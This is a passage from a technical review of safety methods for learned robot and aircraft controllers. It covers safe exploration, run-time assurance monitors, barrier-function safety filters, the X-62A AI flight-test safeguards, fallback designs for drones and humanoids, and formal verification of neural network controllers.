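| Ideal | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% / 100% | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Delay of 60 ms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
| Delay, wind, noise and model errors | 100% / 10% | 100% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

The certificate assumes no delay, so it can't explain the good results with delay. The uncertified library included faster-reacting controllers, which often perform badly with delay, and this may explain much of the difference. No policy stayed safe with a delay of 100 milliseconds, only slightly longer than the one Sun and colleagues measured over a radio link.

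Certification restricts the network to a narrow range of controllers. Their response speeds stay within 20% of a standard design, and the same certification method failed for the wider library. The network also can't produce a manoeuvre that no controller in the library would produce. The late arrivals in wind were due to the network's poor selection of controllers rather than these limits, because the fixed controller came from the same library and was always on time.

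In return, learning only reduced the average hovering error from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres in ideal conditions. A certified library may suit a camera drone that has to hover steadily, but racing depends on the extreme manoeuvres that this library excludes.

### Learning on the real machine

*Safe exploration* means limiting danger while a policy is still learning by trial and error. A crash budget doesn't achieve this on a real drone, because the software learns the crash rate from actual crashes. Even if every version of the policy met a budget of 0.01 crashes per flight, 1,000 practice flights could include about ten crashes, and the early versions would probably crash much more often.

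Some methods start with a safe policy and limit each update so that the next version stays nearly safe. Mestres and colleagues prove such a guarantee, but by their formula, estimating the probability of a violation to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes at least 120,000 flights per update. At 10 seconds per flight, each update would require about two weeks of continuous flying. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this condition.

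Restricting actions during training is more practical. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method of this kind kept violations close to zero throughout training. On a quadrotor task, an unconstrained policy still broke the limits after training because breaking them earned more reward, so more training would not have made it safer.

Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, trained a simulated drone with a safety filter that changed each command only as much as needed to keep the predicted tilt below 60°. The resulting policies followed their path with an average sideways error of 0.06 to 0.07 metres, compared with 0.157 metres for ordinary PPO. They were about as accurate with the filter off, but this doesn't show that they still respected the tilt limit.

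When the drone started far from its path, one version of the filter let it roll to 99.9°, even though the software found a valid correction at every step. The violation counts are hard to interpret because the table lists up to 4,096 episodes with violations, while the stated total is 200 episodes.

Real robots also need *resets*, in which a person puts objects back or stands the robot up after each attempt. That person is often within reach of the robot while it is still learning, so it should be unable to move during this work. Resets also determine the situations the policy starts from in training. If staff always restore the same tidy room, the policy gets little experience of starting beside an obstacle, where Imrie and colleagues' vehicle did worst.

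A person can prevent some of the damage by taking over when a robot is about to fail, as in the earlier experiments with a robot arm. This works best when the robot moves slowly, because a person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react. In that time, a drone flying at 5 metres per second travels more than a metre, and a humanoid's balance controller may send 250 commands.

Intervention can also prevent the learning algorithm from learning to avoid danger. If the supervisor always stops the arm just before a collision, the algorithm never receives a penalty for one, and the policy may keep returning to the same situation. Developers should therefore penalize each safety intervention during training and test the finished policy without relying on the supervisor to prevent failures.

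## Safeguards that override the learned controller during operation

Careful training makes dangerous commands rarer but can't rule them out, so engineers also check the commands while the machine is running. This method, called run-time assurance, has four parts. The learned controller issues commands. A monitor compares the machine's behaviour with fixed limits. A fallback controller, usually a much simpler program, keeps the machine safe when the learned controller is not in charge. A switching rule determines when control passes to the fallback controller and when it returns to the learned one.

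US Air Force F-16s already carry a system that overrides the pilot to prevent crashes into the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Control returns to the pilot once the path is clear. The system works even if the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, because it monitors only the aircraft's path. A monitor for a neural network can work in the same way, without anyone understanding the network's weights.

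### Why simpler parts can carry most of the burden

If a policy issues a dangerous command once in every 100 hours of flight, and the monitor and fallback together fail to handle one such command in 10,000, an accident happens about once in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate for the network alone would take an enormous amount of testing, but engineers can inspect a short monitoring program line by line and analyse a simple fallback with ordinary methods.

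Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. A wrong position estimate could cause the policy to issue a dangerous command and also prevent the monitor from detecting it. The accident rate could then be much closer to once in 100 hours.

The fallback must also be able to recover the machine from any state the policy puts it in. A racing policy may roll a drone upside down at 20 metres per second, and a conventional controller tuned for gentle flight may not recover from that. The monitor therefore has to intervene before the drone reaches such a state, which rules out some of the manoeuvres that made RL attractive.

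### The aviation standard for this design

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269-21, sets out the design for aircraft, especially drones. The standards body ASTM International published the first edition in 2017 and approved the current one, which it lists as active, in July 2021. The untrusted part can be any software or hardware that hasn't gone through normal aviation checks, including a neural network. A person can also be the untrusted part or the fallback.

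The standard adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor and fallback use it. The input manager discards impossible values and tests whether independent measurements agree with a model of how the aircraft can move. The Delft racing team added a similar check to its software, which compared each accelerometer reading with the acceleration expected from physics.

The designer sets an inner limit, which triggers the fallback when crossed, and an outer limit, which is crossed only if the run-time assurance has failed. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the whole recovery, so the standard requires the designer to measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

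The designer must also determine the system's *coverage*, the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can correct it. If the monitor needs a satellite position fix and the fallback can land only in winds below 8 metres per second, the system covers the drone only when both conditions are met. The standard forbids relying on the system outside those conditions.

ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor learned controller. By the earlier arithmetic, a policy that issues a dangerous command every hour would cause 100 times as many accidents as one that does so every 100 hours, if both had the same monitor and fallback.

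One of the standard's aims is to let developers upgrade the untrusted part after certification with little new approval work. This would suit neural networks, since test results otherwise apply to only one version of the weights. But a new version may trigger the fallback more often than the old one, so the developer would have to check for that.

### A safety filter for a drone approaching a wall

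A switch hands over control completely, while a safety filter changes a command only as much as necessary. Most filters in this field use a *control barrier function*, a function h whose value is positive when the machine still has room to stay safe and zero when it has none left.

Take a drone flying straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v and its maximum braking is a. Braking at full strength, it needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the spare distance is

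h = d − v²/(2a)

Let u be the braking the drone applies. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate u, so h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v + vu/a

The filter allows h to shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Under this rule h can never fall faster than an exponential decay, which approaches zero without crossing it. Substituting the expression for dh/dt and solving for u gives the least braking allowed:

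u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

For d = 15 metres, v = 10 metres per second, a = 5 metres per second squared and α = 1 per second, the drone needs 10 metres to stop, so h is 5 metres and the braking command u must be at least 2.5 metres per second squared. The filter leaves harder braking commands unchanged and replaces weaker braking or acceleration commands with braking at 2.5 metres per second squared.

At 30 metres from the wall, h would be 20 metres and the minimum required braking would be −5, so the policy could speed up. At h = 0, the formula requires full braking.

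The guarantee applies to any policy, trained or untrained. It also depends on every number in the formula.

### What errors and delay do to the margin

If the drone's true speed is 11 metres per second but the software still estimates 10, stopping takes 12.1 metres instead of 10, and the spare distance is 2.9 metres instead of 5. The filter should require braking of about 3.7 metres per second squared, but it still requires only 2.5.

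Other errors add up quickly. The figures in the table are for full braking from 15 metres away, with the 90-millisecond delay that Sun and colleagues measured when a ground computer sent commands by radio.

| Condition | Distance needed to stop | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| As the filter assumes | 10.0 m | 5.0 m |
| True speed 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 2.9 m |
| The same, with a 90 ms delay | 13.1 m | 1.9 m |
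| The same, with braking of only 4 m/s² | 16.1 m | None |

In the last row, the drone hits the wall at about 3 metres per second, even though no single error is large. Weaker braking is a realistic fault because thrust falls as the battery drains.

A constant error in the speed estimate also does harm near the wall. If the estimate stays 1 metre per second too low, a drone drifting forward at that speed appears stationary, and the filter applies no braking.

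Engineers can protect against known errors by putting the worst plausible values into the formula. With a speed error of up to 1 metre per second, a delay of 90 milliseconds and braking as weak as 4 metres per second squared, the highest estimated speed the filter can allow at 15 metres drops from 12.2 to 9.6 metres per second. That reduction is reasonable for a delivery drone but would make a racing drone uncompetitive. This method protects only against errors within the assumed limits.

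### Barrier functions in flight

A formula for h is very hard to write for a real aircraft, although it is easy for a wall. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by continuously simulating an escape manoeuvre during flight.

1. The software predicts where the aircraft would go if it began the escape manoeuvre now. For their F-16, this was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.
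2. It finds the smallest safety margin along that path and checks that the manoeuvre ends in a safe condition. The worse of the two results is h.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the escape command in the proportions 1 − λ and λ, where λ = e^(−βh) and β is a constant that the engineer chooses.

With β = 1, the escape manoeuvre has less than 1% of the control at h = 5, about half at h = 0.7 and all of it at h = 0. The pilot therefore feels a gradual push instead of a sudden takeover.

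The team tested the filter in September 2024 on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot deliberately flew toward altitude limits and a boundary on the map, and the aircraft crossed neither. But it exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real control system behaved in more complicated ways than the filter's model. Near the altitude limits, it also bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the filter.

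An earlier version kept a small quadrotor behind a virtual wall, braking it to a stop from more than 100 kilometres per hour. These are among the best flight results for barrier functions, but a person gave the commands in both cases. A neural network can produce faster and stranger commands than a pilot, and the mathematics also covers those if the model of the drone is accurate enough.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier-function filter over a neural network trained with reinforcement learning to fly. The test ran in a detailed simulation of the X-62A, not in real flight.

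### CALOS and the limits of one-step prediction

CALOS, the filter that Cesareo and colleagues used while training a simulated drone, also runs after training. The policy proposes a thrust and three torques. The filter leaves the thrust unchanged and looks for the smallest change to the torques that satisfies five conditions. Four keep the predicted roll and pitch within 60°, and the fifth drives the drone's tilt error and rotation toward zero. An exact version finds the solution by checking 26 combinations of active conditions, and a faster version approximates it.

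On the path used in training, the exact version never broke the roll limit. The results were much worse when the drone started far from the path, which had never happened in training.

| Filter | Largest roll | Longest run of steps beyond 60° |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116.9° | 6 |
| Tilt conditions only | 68.7° | 3 |
| CALOS, approximate | 71.5° | 3 |
| CALOS, exact | 99.9° | 9 |

The exact version's longest run beyond the limit was longer than the longest run with no filter, although its average run was slightly shorter (4.3 steps compared with 5.0). Each row used its own trained policy, so the filters may not be the only cause, but the design suggests two explanations. The optimisation has no torque limit, so it may have accepted corrections that the simulated motors couldn't deliver. The tilt conditions also cover only the next time step, with no equivalent of the braking distance in the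 wall example, so by the time a fast-rolling drone is one step from 60°, it may be too late to stop the roll.

CALOS has not flown. Cesareo and colleagues list the move to real hardware as future work.

### Giving the learned part less authority

A developer can also limit the network to adjusting a conventional autopilot, which flies the aircraft, so a bad output has less effect. Such a design usually has no proof of stability, unlike the certified library of controllers that Tsai and colleagues built.

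In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) added an RL policy to a conventional controller for a simulated fixed-wing drone. The policy estimates, within fixed bounds, how the aircraft differs from the controller's model, and the controller uses these estimates to correct its commands. A safety filter enforces limits on rotation and tilt.

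When the filter changed a command, the learned part of the controller treated the result as a modelling error and tried to correct it, so its estimates grew until they reached their bounds. The researchers solved this by including the filter's changes in the reference behaviour that the policy aims for. In the simulated flight, the drone then followed its commands accurately except where doing so would have broken a limit. With the conventional controller alone, the drone had rolled beyond the limit.

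*Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (Iscan and Temiz, 2026) restricts the learned controller even more. The controller can change only the target speed, altitude and heading sent to the autopilot, and it chooses from a short list of options that always includes no change. The average path error fell from 338.6 to 44.8 metres.

Most of that improvement came from the scenarios where the autopilot alone did worst, and it came with a larger error in airspeed. The learned versions also had a routine for managing the aircraft's energy that the plain autopilot lacked. The test conditions were odd too, since the simulated aircraft weighs 1.56 kilograms and starts at 140 metres per second, or about 500 kilometres per hour. The learning method uses a grid of values instead of a deep network, and the design has no formal safety certificate. The study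 is therefore better evidence that the layout can work than that it would work this well on a real drone.

Neither design has flown, but the octorotor that Coursey and colleagues tested outdoors had a similar layout. Its autopilot kept it in the air throughout, but it strayed almost 5 metres from its route. Limiting the learned controller's authority gives good protection against falling but weaker protection against hitting something nearby. Raguse and colleagues also cite flight tests of RL controllers by other groups, including one on a small business jet.

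### The X-62A dogfights

DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the Air Force Test Pilot School used these safeguards in 2023 when they let AI agents fly the X-62A jet against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme made 21 test flights and that the two jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have collided in about 1.1 seconds.

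Kohler describes the agents as machine learning but doesn't say how they were trained. The method was very likely reinforcement learning, since that produced the neural controller in the 2024 simulation study of the same aircraft.

The agents flew inside several layers of protection:

- The team trained and tested the agents for compliance with flight limits and collision avoidance, as DefenseScoop (2024) reports. It did so because methods for formally verifying such agents were not yet available.
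- The aircraft confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than it can physically handle, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a related flight test.
- A safety trip system can end an experiment. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said it allowed the team to update an agent and fly it again within hours.
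- Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI independently. They never had to during the dogfights.

The first of these layers addressed a serious omission in the early simulations. The programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had no rule against overloading the airframe. The agents consistently beat human pilots in these simulations, but they could have learned to win with turns that would break a real aircraft. The team added the rule before live flights. DARPA (2023) reported some differences between the first live flights and the simulations, but no major problems.

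The safeguards were still in place in 2026. An AI agent intercepted a real jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that all such test flights carry a human safety pilot. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April the Air Force also tested stronger software rules to keep agents within limits set by the user.

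The X-62A is good evidence that a well-funded team can test a learned controller in a dangerous setting without an accident. The jet flies high over a test range with professional pilots ready to intervene, so its record is poor evidence of what happens without such a team. With a home robot, only the owner can intervene, and the owner may be asleep.

### When the estimate is wrong or no action is allowed

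A filter that uses the same position estimate as the policy will fail to prevent a crash if the estimate is wrong. When the Delft drone's accelerometer overloaded, for example, a filter relying on the drifting position estimate could have calculated that the drone was a safe distance from the gate. A separate forward-facing distance sensor might have allowed the filter to detect how close the gate was. This is why the fallback in the ASTM design may use only data that the input manager has checked.

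There may also be no command that satisfies a filter's conditions. If the drone in the wall example is 8 metres from the wall and approaching at 10 metres per second, h is −2 metres and the formula requires braking of 6 metres per second squared, but the drone can brake at only 5. Full braking is still the best choice because it cuts the impact speed to about 4.5 metres per second.

The designer has to decide in advance what the machine does when the safeguard finds no valid correction. CALOS then applies the policy's original command, limited only by what the motors can do. This never happened in Cesareo and colleagues' tests, but it is still a poor default for a machine near people, because the untrusted controller gets full control at the most dangerous moment. A pre-planned emergency stop or climb would be better.

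A person stepping out of a doorway can leave a drone too little room to stop, even when the machine has no fault. The only protection is to fly slowly enough to stop within the range of the sensors. For a sensor range s and a braking deceleration a, the maximum speed is √(2as), or about 5.5 metres per second when s is 3 metres and a is 5 m/s². Delay before braking and the person's own movement would lower this limit.

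### When contact is part of the job

A filter that prevented all contact would make a robot useless in a kitchen, where it has to pick up plates, lean on doors and perhaps hand someone a cup. Figure's Helix 02 closed a drawer with its hip, and a rule against hip contact would have blocked that movement.

The filter can limit speed and force near objects instead of forbidding contact. This is more dependable than a rule that relies on identifying what the robot is touching, because the limit protects a person even if the robot mistakes an elbow for a cushion.

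Force limits also have gaps. A push that is harmless from a padded hand can injure someone if the hand is holding a knife, and even a gentle push can knock over someone who is unsteady. A limit low enough to be safe for everyone may also be too low for the robot to lift a full saucepan. For these tasks, the robot probably needs limits that change with what it is holding and who is nearby, which makes the safety function depend on perception again.

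### Machines that fall when the power goes off

The standard emergency stop for a machine tool cuts its power. Flying drones and two-legged robots have no safe state without power, so their fallback has to keep controlling them.

A drone can fall back on a conventional flight controller that engineers understand well, but a humanoid often has no equivalent. If its RL-trained policy also keeps it standing, a command to stop and stand still depends on the same network that the safeguard is supposed to protect against. The argument that safety can rest on simple parts then fails unless the robot has a second balance controller or a safe way to get to the ground.

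Several measures can reduce the harm, and they fail in different ways.

| Measure | Works without main power? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parachute on a drone | Yes, with its own release | Needs height to open |
| Controlled landing | No | Needs working motors and clear ground |
| Controlled collapse of a biped | No | Needs time and an empty space |
| Wheeled base | Mostly | Can't climb stairs, and can still roll or tip |
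| Low mass and padding | Yes | Limits strength and payload |
| Separate person detection | No | Helps only if the robot can respond safely |

A parachute gives little protection during take-off, landing or a low delivery, because the drone can hit the ground before the parachute fully opens. If opening takes 1.5 seconds, a hovering drone falls about 11 metres in that time. From higher up, a parachute makes the impact much less severe. A 1-kilogram drone descending under a parachute at 5 metres per second has 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 200 joules after falling 20 metres without one.

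In a controlled collapse, the robot crouches or sits before it loses its balance. Lowering the centre of mass of a 30-kilogram robot from 0.9 to 0.45 metres halves the energy of a fall, from about 265 to 132 joules. If a stiff robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres starts to topple from a lean of 2°, it reaches 20° in about 0.9 seconds, so there is very little time to crouch. The robot may also come down on a small child or a pet.

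Wheels, low mass and padding are the most dependable design choices because they don't depend on working software. A robot with a wide wheeled base stays upright when its power is cut, although its arms may need brakes to keep them from dropping. In a home without stairs, legs seem unlikely to add enough to justify the extra risk.

A separate, safety-rated person detector prevents contact instead of softening it. *Safety-rated* means that the developer has designed the detector to meet a stated failure rate and shown that it does. *Separate* means that it has its own sensors and computer, so a fault in the main network can't disable it. The detector has to work at long range. Suppose a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second takes half a second to detect someone and another second to stop. It travels about 1.4 metres in that time, while a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second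 covers another 2.4. The detector would have to trigger at 3.8 metres, which is more than the length of many kitchens. A home robot would therefore have to move much more slowly whenever people are around.

Agility Robotics, an American company, combined some of these measures in Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories that it unveiled in September 2026. Earlier versions had to work behind barriers. Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It also warns people with lights or sounds before it moves.

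Sitting is a sensible response for a robot with no passive safe state, a problem that ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for robots that balance actively, is meant to address. But Digit 5 still needs power and working balance to sit down, and it can be carrying 50 pounds (23 kilograms) at the time. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones, but gives no failure rate for the person detection. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation by the launch, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide very little evidence of how reliably Digit 5 will detect a person standing next to it.

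## Proving properties of a neural network controller

A safety filter corrects a network's commands without examining the network itself. Engineers can also analyse the network before deployment, and sometimes they can prove that it respects a limit for every input in a range, including inputs that no test has tried. The value of such a proof depends on which of these questions it answers:

1. Does the network's output stay within bounds for every input in a given set?
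2. Does the network, combined with a mathematical model of the machine, keep that model in a safe set over time?
3. Does the real machine stay safe?

Engineers can use mathematics to answer questions about the network and the model of the machine for some small controllers. Answering questions about the real machine also requires measuring how closely the model matches it.

### Pushing an interval through a network

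Many of the networks in this research consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(s) = max(0, s).

Suppose a tiny network of this kind helps control a drone's height. Its input x is the drone's height above its target, which ranges from −1 to 1 metre. Its output y is extra thrust in newtons, and the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value from the bounds on the units before it.

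| Quantity | Formula | True range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, h₁ | ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| First layer, h₂ | ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Second layer, k₁ | ReLU(h₁ + h₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Second layer, k₂ | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Output, y | k₁ − k₂ | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |

The bounds are exact after the first layer, but the output bound is three times too wide because the intervals don't include the relationship between h₁ and h₂. The two can never both equal 1, since the height error can't be positive and negative at once. Each further layer can add more error of this kind, so the bounds for a deep network are often too loose to be useful.

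Here the upper bound of 2 exceeds the limit of 1.5, so the method fails to prove a property that is true. Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. The same calculation gives y between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 0, and y between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Neither upper bound exceeds 1.5, which completes the proof.

### Exact and approximate methods

An exact method uses the fact that every ReLU unit is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear formula that a computer can check easily. The four units above have 16 conceivable patterns, of which only two matter, but 300 units have about 10⁹⁰.

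Exact tools therefore use solvers that rule out most patterns without trying them. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logical search with arithmetic, while mixed-integer linear programming represents each unit's on-off state as a variable that must be 0 or 1. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the problem is NP-complete. The hardest cases can therefore still take exponentially long.

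Approximate methods calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain the true one but may be wider. If the whole calculated range is safe, the property holds; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Linear bound propagation gives much tighter ranges than plain intervals because it bounds each unit with linear formulas in the inputs, which preserve some of the connections between units. The best current tools combine it with *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into smaller pieces, as in the drone example, until every piece is proved or one yields a counterexample.

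The best-known test case is a set of 45 networks based on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and outputs advice on which way to turn. A typical property restricts the advice the network may give in every encounter within certain ranges of distance, angle and speed.

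Early checks of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026, three tools could settle all 186 standard checks with a limit of about two minutes per check. The properties held in 139 checks and failed in 47. A failure means the network gives forbidden advice for at least one input, which may or may not lead to a collision.

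The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. But the largest networks are image classifiers, and their checks cover only small changes to individual pictures.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or a counterexample that the organisers could not confirm. Another weakness is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real processors round every result. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer could at least run two independent tools.

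### Why average accuracy says little about the worst case

The strongest reason to want proofs about all inputs is the existence of *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Sasaki and colleagues recount the original finding that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a well-trained network misclassify it.

The 2026 competition included three networks that recognise road signs, with accuracies of 96%, 95% and 82% on German test images. The tools checked whether small changes to nine randomly chosen images could alter the answer, using five sizes of change for each image. The winning tool found a change that altered the answer in 36 of the 45 checks, and no tool proved that any of the images was safe from such changes.

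Training against such changes helps, but it doesn't fully protect a network. One network in the competition, trained specifically for provable robustness, classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. The verifier proved that the answer stayed correct under every tiny change to the pixels for only 66.0% of the images. It ran out of time on 6.6%, and for the other 11% that the network had classified correctly, it found a change that made the answer wrong.

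The equivalent problem in a motor-control network is a small error in the estimated speed or tilt that causes a large change in the command. Random sensor noise is unlikely to produce the worst possible error in any one reading, but a controller that issues 500 commands a second processes 1.8 million observations an hour. Some errors, such as a drifting position estimate, also persist for many readings in a row.

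### Following the machine over time

A bound on each command doesn't show where the machine will end up, because a series of individually reasonable commands can still lead to a crash. *Closed-loop reachability* analysis combines the network with equations for the machine's motion. In the notation of Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, slightly simplified, the next state is

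x + (F(x) + Bu(x) + ε)δ

where F describes how the machine moves by itself, u(x) is the network's command, B describes the command's effect, ε is a disturbance within stated limits, and δ is the time step.

1. The engineers define a set of starting states, such as all positions within 40 centimetres of a point.
2. The tool bounds the network's commands over that set.
3. It puts the states, commands and disturbances into the equations and calculates a set that contains every possible next state.
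4. It checks whether that set overlaps any unsafe state.
5. It repeats the process from the new set until the end of the chosen period.

The calculated sets can grow without limit even when the machine is stable. Suppose a drone starts up to 1 metre to either side of its path, the network commands u = −x, where x is the drone's distance to the right of the path, and each step adds half the command to x. The true error halves at every step. If the tool bounds the command separately from the position, it must allow for a drone that is 1 metre to the right and is commanded to go further right. The calculated error then grows by half at every step. After ten steps, the true error is at most 1 millimetre, but the calculated bound is 58 metres.

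Better tools keep the formula that links the command to the state. They can also split the set into smaller pieces, but the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving each variable's range once produces 16 pieces for four variables and 4,096 for twelve.

### The largest systems verified so far

Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results of an annual comparison of closed-loop tools. The table shows some of the results from CORA, a tool that the Technical University of Munich develops.

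| Simulated system | State variables | Network | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Rotating body avoiding unsafe states | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | Proved in 5 s |
| Robot passing an obstacle, ordinary RL | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| Same robot, RL with robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 2 s |
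| Spacecraft docking, RL | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Inconclusive |

All these results apply to equations that model the system, and no hardware tests followed. On each axis, the quadrotor proof covers starting positions within 0.4 metres of zero and starting speeds of up to 0.4 metres per second, but the drone must start perfectly level and without rotating. The equations leave out wind and sensor error.

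The quadrotor result also depends on how the tool models time. Akinwande and colleagues tested a version in which the state changes in separate steps, and none of the six tools they compared could certify it. Two did not support the problem, and the other four, including CORA, gave inconclusive results.

The largest system in the table with a controller described as RL-trained has only four state variables. The docking controller looked stable in simulation, but the set CORA calculated grew until it was useless. Training can make a proof much easier, as the two robot controllers show. The developers trained the robust version on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, and verifying it took less than a hundredth of the time needed for the other. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) also builds verification into training and tests this on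 models of a quadrotor and a wheeled vehicle.

Some proofs cover less than they appear to. Researchers used CORA to prove that a controller could balance a pole on a moving cart, but only after they cut the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size, which left 2.6% of the original set of starting states. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a drone modelled on a gliding seed and found that the tools' limitations and the complexity of the drone's motion restricted what they could verify.

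Closed-loop analysis can also find dangers that a check of the network alone would miss. One benchmark models a system related to ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. CORA proved that the aircraft avoided a near-collision for two of four starting descent rates if the pilot always responded with medium acceleration. With the same network but the worst permitted pilot response, only one of the four rates was safe.

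### Certificates without a time limit

A reachability proof covers a few seconds, while a drone may fly for half an hour. A *Lyapunov function* can provide a guarantee with no time limit. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which works like height in the bowl described earlier for the certified library of controllers. Within a chosen region, it must satisfy two conditions:

- V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else.
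- V falls at every step under the network's control, except at the target.

For the drone whose sideways error halves at each step, V = x² works because each value is a quarter of the previous one. If wind can push the drone by up to 0.1 metres per step, V is certain to fall only while the error is above 0.2 metres. The certificate then proves only that the drone gets close to its path.

The guarantee covers only starting states where the Lyapunov function V is below a threshold, set so that all states below it lie within the checked region. From other starting states, the machine could leave the checked region while V was still falling. The *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the machine is certain to return to its target.

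Finding V by hand is difficult for a complicated machine, so researchers train a second neural network to represent it.

1. They train the V network, and often the controller too, to satisfy the conditions at many sampled states.
2. A verifier, such as an SMT solver, searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If it finds one, they add that state to the training data and train again.
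4. They stop when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a network whose structure guarantees that the Lyapunov function V is positive away from the target, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check.

A *barrier certificate* proves that the machine avoids unsafe states, but not that it reaches a target. It applies the idea behind the barrier-function filters to a fixed controller. The certificate is a function h that is zero or positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If h is zero or positive at one state, it must also be zero or positive at the next. The machine then cannot reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

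A trained certificate is not a proof until a verifier has checked it. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contained 12 learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each had to hold throughout a bounded state space, but six did not.

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports that learned Lyapunov functions have been exactly verified for systems with six to twelve state variables. The competition also included a Lyapunov benchmark for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six inputs and only 275 parameters. Two tools settled all 80 checks, finding 68 true and 12 false, while no other tool settled more than nine. The benchmark's designers made the problem manageable by replacing the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network that approximates them, so a proof applies to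 an approximation of a model of the drone.

### Why camera policies are out of reach

The Delft racing network is the same size as the one in the quadrotor proof, and engineers can state a realistic range for each of its inputs, such as speed and tilt. Checking the network alone is therefore practical for controllers like this. Closed-loop proofs are harder at racing frequencies, because five seconds at 500 commands a second is 2,500 steps, compared with 50 in the quadrotor proof.

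A humanoid's balance controller would be much harder to verify. A robot with 30 joints has 60 state variables for joint angles and speeds alone, and its equations of motion change whenever a foot or hand touches something.

Policies that act directly on camera images are hard to verify for a more basic reason than their size. A proof needs a precise description of the possible inputs, and no one can specify every image a kitchen may produce, with every arrangement of people, pets, dishes, reflections and shadows. Proofs usually cover small pixel changes to one photograph instead. Nearly all of the resulting images are the same photograph with added noise, and none shows the kitchen with the light switched off.

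These proofs are narrow. In a competition benchmark on indoor robots, tools check whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by a tiny amount, for example 0.01 millimetres. A robot walking at 1.4 metres per second moves that far in about 7 microseconds. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 checks and proved 93 of them.

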